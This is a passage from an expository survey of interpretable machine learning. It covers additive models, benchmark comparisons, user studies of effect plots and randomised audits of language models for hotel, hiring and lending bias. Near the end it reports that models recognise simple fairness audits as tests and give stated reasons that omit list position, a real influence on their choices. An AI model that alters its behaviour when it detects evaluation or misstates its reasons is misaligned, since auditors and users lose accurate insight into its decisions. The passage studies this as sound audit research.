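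Correlation makes the choice of convention matter more. In the earlier example of f = x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the PD curve for x₁ was flat and the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve was 0.45x₁². Purification requires the interaction to average zero at every value of either covariate, a condition that Asashiba and colleagues also use and call strict centring. Under this condition, the main effect of x₁ is ρ/(1 + ρ²) times x₁², or about 0.50x₁². An analyst who publishes a main effect from such a model should therefore say which convention produced it.

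### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

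A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairwise terms. The model's asthma term showed the supposed benefit of asthma, which a doctor could recognise as a result of treatment.

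The asthma term was correct as both a model effect and a population effect. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know each patient's risk without intensive care, and for that decision the term had the wrong sign. In an additive model, an analyst can correct a single term by hand without changing the rest. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because correlated covariates could absorb part of its effect.

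The case is weaker evidence against marginal effects than it may seem. If the neural network had learned the pattern, its AME for asthma would also have been negative, and computing an AME for every covariate is easy. The additive model's advantage is that its curves and heat maps describe it completely, whereas a network might also contain a dangerous pattern that involves three covariates at once and appears in none of the AMEs. With either model, someone with medical knowledge still has to spot the odd results.

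### How much accuracy additive models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. For structured data with meaningful covariates, Rudin expects simple classifiers to perform about as well as complex ones. Researchers can now check this for EBMs on large benchmarks.

*TabArena* (2025) started from 1,053 datasets in earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. For yes-or-no outcomes, it measures error as one minus the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For outcomes with more categories, it uses log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and for numerical outcomes it uses the root-mean-square error. It reports each model's "improvability", which is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, averaged over the datasets.

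*TabAbax* (2026) reports November 2026 results on the same benchmark, which by then covered 99 methods. Many of the new methods are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many other datasets, often synthetic ones. The user supplies a table of past cases along with the new cases, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Kumo-Tabular had the highest overall rating. The other models in the table are averages of several tuned versions, and lower numbers are better.

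| Model | All 51 datasets, 2025 | All 51 datasets, 2026 | 38 classification datasets, 2026 | 13 regression datasets, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular | – | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 7.6% | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 8.3% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 14.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 14.9% | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
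| Linear model | 30.6% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The older models look worse in 2026 because the best competitor has improved. On a dataset where every model scored its overall 2026 average, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. The linear model's error would be about 20% higher than the EBM's, so the EBM's curves and pairwise terms recover much of the accuracy that a linear model loses. The EBM is also slightly ahead of the random forest overall.

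A large percentage difference in error can be a small difference in AUC. If the best model has an AUC of 0.950, an improvability of 20.6% corresponds to an AUC of 0.937, and LightGBM's 17.1% to 0.940. The EBM in the table is an average of several models, which is harder to interpret than a single model. A single tuned EBM scored 21.2%.

The difference between two models' Elo ratings on the benchmark indicates how often one should beat the other. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%. LightGBM's lead of 156 points over the EBM implies a win rate of about 71% across datasets, and Kumo-Tabular's lead of 703 points implies about 98%. An EBM is therefore a reasonable substitute for boosted trees on many datasets, but it rarely matches the best model available in late 2026.

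Additive models do somewhat better on other collections of datasets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested a spline model with all pairwise terms on 300 datasets. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in classification.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested predictions in regions without training data. For each dataset, they used a search algorithm to look for a region in the middle of the data that would be hard to predict from the rest, and they then trained the models without it. On 18 of 22 datasets, R² fell less for the spline model than for LightGBM. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of the total, and the median was 0.12. They had excluded datasets on which both models failed or both did very well. The result fits the earlier simulations, in which a smooth additive model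 with pairwise terms extrapolated better than boosted trees.

Comparisons of additive models with neural networks have not shown either to be clearly better. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. In these papers, the network was judged better for 27% of the datasets and the additive model for 19%, and most of the remaining results were unclear. The reported error measures showed no consistent advantage for either, though networks tended to do better with more observations and more covariates. The datasets were mostly small, with a median of 1,400 observations and seven covariates. Of the networks whose depth was reported, 70% had a single hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about the large networks that now lead the benchmarks.

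Rudin also objects that all such benchmarks keep the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. This seems plausible for messy records, but it is one researcher's experience, and a benchmark of finished tables can't test it.

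An analyst can measure the accuracy gap between simple and complex models on the data at hand. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving on to an additive one and then to more complex ones, and checking at each step how much accuracy improves.

### Turning a black box into an additive model

An analyst who already has an accurate black box can try to convert it into additive form. As described earlier, Asashiba and colleagues did this for a neural network, and the additive copy explained all but 0.53% of the variance in the network's predictions on new data. The typical gap between the copy's predictions and the network's was therefore about 7% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions (√0.0053 ≈ 0.073).

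This copy is an imitation in Rudin's sense, so her dilemma applies. An analyst could use a copy this close for prediction and discard the network, while a much worse copy would describe a different model. The conversion at least measures the loss, and the analyst can decide in advance how much is acceptable.

The additive copy also has an advantage over PD when covariates are correlated. It is fitted only to the predictions for real observations, so two models that make the same predictions on the data get the same copy, even if they differ elsewhere. Hiding an effect in corners of the covariate space that contain no data should therefore hardly change the copy.

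The number of pairs of covariates still limits the method. With the settings from Asashiba and colleagues' speed test, it needs 3,400 parameters for 16 covariates and would need more than 41,000 for the 57 covariates in the spam data.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, report the unexplained part for each person. They split a prediction into ALE curves and a remainder. A student's predicted probability of going to college might be

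0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01

where 0.23 is the average, 0.09 comes from good mathematics results, −0.02 from low family income, and 0.01 is what the curves fail to reproduce. Shapley values have no such remainder, because they must add up exactly to the prediction.

Pan and colleagues then trained a small language model to give the estimate and describe its parts in plain language. In a simulation where the model learned from the true effects, its estimates correlated with them at more than 0.90. They call this nearly lossless, which is generous, since a correlation of 0.90 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. When the language model learned from a realistic black box instead, almost all the remaining error came from the black box, and the descriptions were just as fluent when the estimates were poor.

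Another approach takes only a list of interactions from the black box. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) identified the combinations of covariates that mattered most in TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, and gave them to an EBM. The EBM then learned its curves from the real outcomes rather than from TabPFN's predictions. In a comparison of nine ways to choose interactions, this one had an average rank of 3.5 for regression error, against 4.6 for the EBM software's usual method. The choice of method mattered less as the number of interactions increased.

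On one collection of regression datasets, the EBM with four such interactions had an average rank of 2.3 among six models, compared with 3.3 for XGBoost and 1.6 for TabPFN itself. All these datasets had fewer than 2,000 observations and fewer than ten covariates, which may explain why the EBM beat boosted trees here but not in the larger benchmark.

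## Experiments with people who read effect estimates

The curves of an additive model describe it completely, but they make it interpretable only if people can read them. The same is true of coefficients and marginal effects. Researchers usually test this by showing people some description of a model and asking them to:

- predict the model's output for a new case, which researchers call simulation
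- notice when a prediction is badly wrong
- make a better estimate or decision with the model's help
- say how confident they are in the model, or in their own understanding of it

A reader can predict a model's output well and still misjudge the true value, or the reverse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a linear model that values a Manhattan apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The formula gives $1.19 million for a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet that sold for $649,000. Suppose one reader works through the formula and accepts its answer as the apartment's value. Another can't see the formula, guesses that the model will predict $900,000, and thinks the apartment is worth $800,000.

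| Measure | Reader who calculates | Reader who guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in predicting the model's output | $0 | $290,000 |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | $0 | $390,000 |
| Error in own estimate of the price | $541,000 | $151,000 |

The reader who calculates understands the model perfectly but makes the worse estimate. For an ordinary apartment, where the model is more accurate, accepting its answer would usually work better.

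### Visible and hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of twelve apartments. Four groups had a linear model with either two or eight covariates and either visible or hidden coefficients, and a fifth group had no model. The two models made the same rounded predictions for eleven of the apartments, so differences between the groups came from the presentation.

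People who saw the coefficients of the two-covariate model predicted its output best. Those who saw eight coefficients did worst, worse even than people who saw none. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the model itself. Those who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those whose model had eight hidden coefficients, but reported slightly more confidence in it.

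The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this implausible figure than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, it also disappeared among those who saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They suggest hiding a model's coefficients until someone asks for them.

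The model's mistake was to omit the interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, since a third bathroom presumably adds less value to an apartment with only one bedroom. A reader could see this mistake in the coefficient, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Yet people who were shown the coefficient corrected the prediction less than people who were not.

In a linear model the coefficient equals the AME, so the groups who saw coefficients were effectively reading AMEs. They also had the easiest case, in which the effect is the same for every apartment. But the experiments compared coefficients with no explanation, so they can't show whether people understand coefficients or AMEs better when the two differ.

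### Data scientists and additive-model plots

Professionals also struggle. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts who earned more than $50,000 in US census data from 1994. Six saw the curves of an additive model built from boosted trees, and the other five saw Shapley plots of an ordinary boosted model with about the same accuracy.

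The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. One participant decided that it made sense, remarking, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only three recognised that two covariates both recorded education, which can split the effect between them, much like the spillover in the earlier simulations. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

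Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those shown additive-model plots answered factual questions about them more accurately than those shown Shapley plots, and found the task less demanding. But hardly anyone in either group could explain the numbers. When asked what the score axis of a single covariate's plot represented, 1.9% described it accurately, 7.5% described it partly accurately, 43% more or less repeated the axis title, and 47.6% didn't understand it.

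For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the covariate names in some plots so that the least important covariates appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but were about as willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness as low. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

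The curves of an additive model have the same shape as its PD and ALE curves, so people would probably misread PD and ALE curves too. Part of the difficulty may be that the scores were in log-odds. An AME in percentage points would avoid that problem, but the survey didn't include one.

### Individual curves and lay readers

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed mostly lay readers to compare six kinds of explanation, with about 75 people for each kind. The model was a boosted tree ensemble that recommended whether to approve loans. It was biased, recommending approval for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each person saw seven recommendations with explanations and answered questions about what the model would decide, which covariate mattered most and which covariates pushed the decision towards yes or no.

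| Explanation | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME (weights from a linear imitation of the model near one case) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| Shapley values, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Shapley values, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Individual curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

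Readers of individual curves perceived the least bias and trusted the biased model the most, although their comprehension was close to the lowest. People were also poor judges of their own understanding, as their ratings of it correlated only 0.33 with their comprehension scores.

The comprehension questions put the curves at a disadvantage. The first four tools in the table display a contribution for each covariate, while a reader of curves has to infer it from how much each curve rises and falls. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the curves aren't designed to show importance. None of the questions was about how the prediction would change if a covariate changed, which the curves do show.

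In a follow-up experiment, readers could hover over a curve to see the covariate's contribution as a number. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26. The gain in comprehension is large, but readers could get the answers to some of the comprehension questions directly from the added numbers.

The other two changes are less certain. With about 75 people per version, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations would normally have a p-value of about 0.18, but Kaufman and colleagues report one below 0.001. They may have treated each person's seven sets of answers as coming from seven different people.

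Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested whether readers know what a plot doesn't show. Their model was a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. In an online trial with 316 people, half saw individual curves and half saw Shapley values. Each person then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The plots contained the answers to only four of the questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

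Some participants practised with a chatbot first, but nobody could use it during the test. The table shows how often people recognised that a question had no answer in the plot.

| Help before the test | Individual curves | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short note about the plot | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| A chatbot that explained what the plot couldn't show | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| A chatbot that also supplied a more suitable plot | 60.6% | 65.7% |

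In earlier interviews, all nine participants used the slope or shape of a curve to judge how much a covariate had contributed to the applicant's score. As the penguin regression showed, a covariate can have a steep slope but a Shapley value of zero. The mistake is understandable, because Xuan and colleagues asked which factors had the "biggest impact" on the score, and changing a covariate with a steep curve would have a big impact.

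### Averages, interactions and causes

All nine people in the interviews also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants, and that they could add up the effects of changing several covariates. Both assumptions are safe only if the covariates don't interact in the model, but a neural network can contain many interactions. The online trial avoided the problem of adding effects by asking about changes to a single covariate.

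Someone who applies one person's effect to everybody would presumably also apply an average effect to each person. None of these experiments tested this by showing readers a black-box model's AME and then asking about individuals.

Plotting the interactions may not be enough to correct such assumptions. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that displays interactions between several covariates. The participants who tested it all had a lot of experience with machine learning, but they all struggled with the interaction display. Three eventually felt that they understood it.

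Readers may also miss extrapolation. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends showing a PD plot next to the distribution of its covariate, so that health professionals can see where data are scarce. Two of the experts consulted warned that people without enough knowledge of AI may struggle to relate the plot to the distribution. Even readers who can do this could miss extrapolation caused by correlated covariates, because the display shows only one covariate's distribution.

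The evidence on causal misreadings is mostly anecdotal. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit, which supplied a cause for a pattern in the model. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the two coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's, even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. They seem to have adopted the coefficients as their own view of the housing market, though not necessarily as causal effects.

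The loan and credit-card studies can't show whether people misread effect estimates as causal, because their questions are about the model's own decision, which does change when the inputs change. A test of causal misreading needs an outcome outside the model, such as death in the pneumonia example.

### A trial of coefficients against marginal effects

None of these experiments randomly assigned some readers to coefficients and others to marginal effects, and none used ALE curves. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), 10 novices and 10 experts interpreted PD plots, but the study was designed to assess the software's usability and people's satisfaction with the explanations.

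A logistic regression would suit a direct comparison, because its coefficients and marginal effects describe the same predictions on different scales. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of four groups:

- coefficients
- AMEs in percentage points
- AMEs with separate averages for subgroups
- predictions only

In the first logistic example, a unit step added 7.5, 23.1 or 3.1 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. If equal numbers of people start at each probability, the AME is 11.2 points. A reader who applies it to everyone will be wrong by 3.7, 11.9 and 8.1 points, respectively. The researchers could recognise this misreading from the pattern of answers.

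The trial should also include a planted error, such as a missing interaction, and a decision based on simulated data with known causal effects. The correct answer to some questions should be "cannot tell". Readers should rate their confidence in every answer. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups with 80% power takes about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 for all four. With 75 people per group, the smallest difference the trial could detect with the same power would be about 0.46 standard deviations.

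A second stage could compare the AMEs of a boosted tree ensemble with the curves of an additive model. As in the apartment experiments, the researchers should choose test cases for which both models make the same prediction, so that any difference in how people perform comes from what they read.

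## Randomised audits of language models

The models in the previous sections take a row of numbers or categories as input. A large language model takes text, so a hotel's price is only a few words in a longer description. An auditor can still measure the effect of price by generating thousands of descriptions with each attribute set at random, asking the model to choose, and comparing how often it picks hotels at $129 and at $249.

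Randomised audits come from research on people. Labour economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In conjoint experiments, survey respondents choose between profiles, such as those of two political candidates, whose many attributes all vary at random.

### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), defined the quantity that conjoint experiments usually report, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Let x be the attribute of interest, and let z stand for the option's other attributes and those of its competitors. If f(x, z) is the chance that the model picks the option, the effect of changing x from x₀ to x₁ is

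AMCE = Σ_z π(z) · [f(x₁, z) − f(x₀, z)]

where π(z) is the probability of each combination z. This is an average of forward differences, like the AME, but over combinations that the auditor invented instead of observations in a dataset.

A single answer shows which option the model picked, not the chance f(x, z). Randomisation gets around this. The auditor draws x independently of z, so options with x₁ and options with x₀ have the same mix of other attributes, apart from chance. Therefore

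AMCE = (share picked among options with x₁) − (share picked among options with x₀)

The M plot also compares raw averages like this, and it failed its check because the average z changed along with x. Expensive hotels would probably also have better ratings in a log of real recommendations, for example, but they don't in a randomised audit, so the raw comparison gives the right answer there. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) stress in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that this holds even if the attributes interact. A linear regression with an indicator for each attribute level estimates all the AMCEs at once.

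The effect is causal because the auditor changes the input and the outcome is the model's answer. But it is only an effect on that answer, so it doesn't show whether guests would enjoy the hotel more or whether a better rating would bring in more bookings.

Hainmueller and colleagues also assume that earlier tasks don't influence later ones and that the order of the options doesn't matter. An auditor can guarantee the first assumption by starting a new conversation for every request. The order often does matter for language models, so auditors randomise it too and measure its effect.

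### Twelve models and five hotels

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to recommend one of five invented hotels. Every hotel had four stars and was near the city centre, and seven other attributes varied at random. These attributes allow 432 different hotels and about 15 trillion lists of five, too many to test them all. The main part of the audit was designed to use 3,024 lists for each model, with 112 for every combination of three types of traveller and nine wordings of the request.

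The models were Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro; GPT-4o mini; and the open-weight models Llama 3.2 (3B), Qwen 2.5 (3B), Phi-3 mini and Mixtral 8x7B. Several were already old when the audit appeared in June 2026, and the results may not hold for the newer versions of the leading models that have come out since.

| Change in the description | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
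| --- | --- | --- |
| Guest rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 | 9.4 to 10.7 |
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | 30.9 to 32.4 |
| Price of $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 | −22.2 to −20.5 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 | −30.8 to −29.3 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | 11.0 to 12.2 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | 7.6 to 9.1 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
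| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 | −2.4 to −1.2 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| Last on the list instead of first | −3.7 | −4.7 to −2.7 |

With five hotels on each list, the average chance of being chosen is 20%. The rating effects therefore imply chances of about 6%, 16% and 38% for hotels rated 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7. The second step up in rating raises the chance about twice as much as the first. For price, the first $60 increase causes most of the drop.

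The result for management responses is more informative than an ordinary non-significant effect because the whole interval lies well within 1.5 points, which Baig and colleagues had set before collecting the data as the smallest effect worth caring about. Hotels that reply to reviews to influence these models are probably wasting their time, at least on average across the panel.

The narrow intervals can mislead, though, because they account for the random choice of lists but not for the choice of models. The effect of eco-certification ranged from +0.2 points in one model to +29.9 in another, so the interval of 11.0 to 12.2 gives very little information about the effect in a thirteenth model.

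Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give more weight to eco-certification, and less to management responses and brands, than human travellers do. This comparison is less certain than the effects themselves, because they took the human order of importance from earlier studies instead of showing travellers the same lists. Two of the three researchers work for a travel company, which paid for the computing.

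The audit also cannot replace market research. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with language models in place of the human respondents. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes reproduced the direction of the human effects but did poorly on their size and on differences between subgroups.

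### List position and type of traveller

A hotel's position on the list contains no information about the hotel, yet it had a larger effect on the panel's results than chain membership or the age of the latest review. The pooled effect of 3.7 points is not typical of the individual models. Position had little effect on most of them, but first place added about 26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost as much as a top rating added for the panel as a whole. If all twelve models count equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash contributes about 2.2 of the 3.7 points, and the other eleven models average less than 2.

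Baig and colleagues also convert effects into dollars per night. Between $129 and $249, a hotel loses an average of 30.0/120 = 0.25 points for each extra dollar. First place adds 2.9 points compared with the average of the other four places, which is equivalent to $11.70. But the price effect isn't linear. A hotel loses 0.36 points per dollar in the lower half of the range and 0.14 in the upper half, so first place would be worth about $8 in the lower half and about $20 in the upper half.

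Each request began with a sentence about the traveller, and the effects changed with it. The table gives them in dollars per night.

| Attribute | Business traveller | Family on a budget | Couple who value sustainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | 152.8 | 98.2 | 135.2 |
| Eco-certification | 39.3 | 36.8 | 65.4 |
| Part of a chain | 0.7 | −5.3 | −16.5 |
| First on the list | 18.8 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

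The family's figures are low partly because every figure in the table is divided by the price effect, which is largest when the traveller is on a budget. Dividing by the value of a top rating instead removes price from the comparison. Eco-certification is then worth 26% of a top rating for the business traveller, 37% for the family and 48% for the couple, although the business traveller and the family looked almost the same in dollars.

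The attributes also interacted. A high rating helped more when it was based on many reviews, which is sensible because an average of 2,100 reviews is more reliable than an average of 45.

### Stated reasons and measured effects

After each choice, the models also had to give a reason in one or two sentences. This makes it possible to test whether the explanation mentions what changed the choice, which can't be done with a random forest. Baig and colleagues counted how often each model's reasons mentioned each attribute and compared this with the attribute's importance, defined as its largest AMCE divided by the sum of the largest AMCEs of all attributes. Rating has an importance of 35.7% and price 33.8%.

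The rank correlation between mentions and importance ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69. With at most eight attributes to rank, though, a correlation below about 0.74 wouldn't differ significantly from zero.

The mismatches between the importance of individual attributes and the models' stated reasons are more useful. List position had an importance of 4.1%, but the models mentioned it in no more than 0.7% of their reasons. They also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which had an importance of 9.4%. Brand had an importance of 2.0% across the panel, but one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons.

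The brand figures don't prove that the model's explanations were wrong. The 55% is for one model, while the 2.0% covers all twelve, and opposite effects in different choices may have cancelled out. The explanations fail more clearly on list position, especially for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anyone who relied on that model's explanations would have missed one of the largest influences on its choices.

Asking for the reason before the choice changed the effects by at most 0.8 points, so the order doesn't seem to explain the gap.

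### Hiring, lending and medical triage

Audits of decisions about people usually test whether race or gender changes the outcome. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used 12 applicant or patient profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and presented every profile under 40 names that signal race and gender. Each model rated every profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it in a group of four.

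None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the gap in the share shortlisted was −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to 0.2). The rankings in lending and triage were less precise and could not rule out a penalty as large as the one found in an earlier audit of charitable aid.

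First place on the list again had an effect, improving a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference was not significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can recognise simple audits. When four applications differed in only one detail (the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood), the models ranked them all equal. When asked later what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, that figure fell to 2%. Besides saving requests, varying many attributes at once therefore makes an audit harder to recognise.

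Without proper balance, an audit can mistake differences between applications for an effect of names. In one check, rewording the instructions for a subset of applications seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, mostly because Black and White names had ended up on different applications in that subset. The apparent penalty shrank to 0.01 points when the analysis compared names on the same applications.

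Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, stated race and gender outright. The audit covered 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Five attributes with two levels each give only 32 profiles, so every model could rate all of them, ten times per setting. Each AMCE is then an average over the 16 combinations of the other four attributes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effects were:

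| Comparison | Credit | Hiring | Rental housing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black instead of White | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| Degree instead of no degree | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |

All nine effects are statistically significant but small. Whether a one-point difference changes a decision depends on where a bank or employer sets its threshold. The average also hides differences between models. In credit, 14 of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower than White applicants.

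The two audits may differ because a name is a weaker signal than an explicit label, or because they tested mostly different models. Some models may also have recognised Chupilkin's prompts as a test, since the applicant's race appears at the start, but Chupilkin didn't check this.

### Opposed effects and unrealistic profiles

A model can treat two groups differently even when the AMCE is near zero. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of a software developer with a project on a ten-point scale. An Arabic-sounding name changed the average score by only 0.001 points. But it lowered the score by 0.026 for a candidate who matched the project perfectly, and raised it by about 0.045 for one who fell short only in experience. Both effects are very small compared with the penalty for too little experience, which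 was 2.25 points. An additive regression explained 90% of the variance in the scores, so in this case the average effects describe the model's scoring fairly completely.

The sign of the average can also mislead when effects differ in direction. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that the AMCE combines the direction of preferences with their strength, so it can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. Suppose seven of the twelve hotel models favoured chains by 1 point and five penalised them by 6. The average would be −1.9, close to the actual −1.8, even though most of the models preferred chains.

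The average also depends on π(z), which the auditor chooses. A third of the requests in the hotel audit came from the couple who value sustainability. If such couples made up 5% of travellers, with the rest split evenly between business travellers and families, eco-certification would be worth roughly $39 per night instead of $46.

Most conjoint studies make every attribute level equally likely, which can produce very odd profiles. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between candidates for the US Congress. Two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with 3 of 296 actual Republican legislators. With these profiles, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues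 weighted the profiles to resemble real politicians, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

Reweighting can't correct for information that the descriptions leave out. Real hotel listings have photographs and written reviews, and a travel assistant has to search for hotels before it can choose among five. Real applicants' attributes are also correlated. If a model penalises short work histories, a group with less experience will receive lower scores on average, even if the AMCE of belonging to that group is zero.

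An auditor can start from real cases instead. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 financial profiles from US mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023. They presented each profile twice to four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Llama adapted for finance), once with a neighbourhood where most residents belong to minorities and once with a similar but mostly White one. This keeps the real correlations among income, debt and loan size, and changes only the neighbourhood. They found that racial disparities can be hidden in the reasons a model gives for a denial, so an audit that measures only approval rates may miss them.
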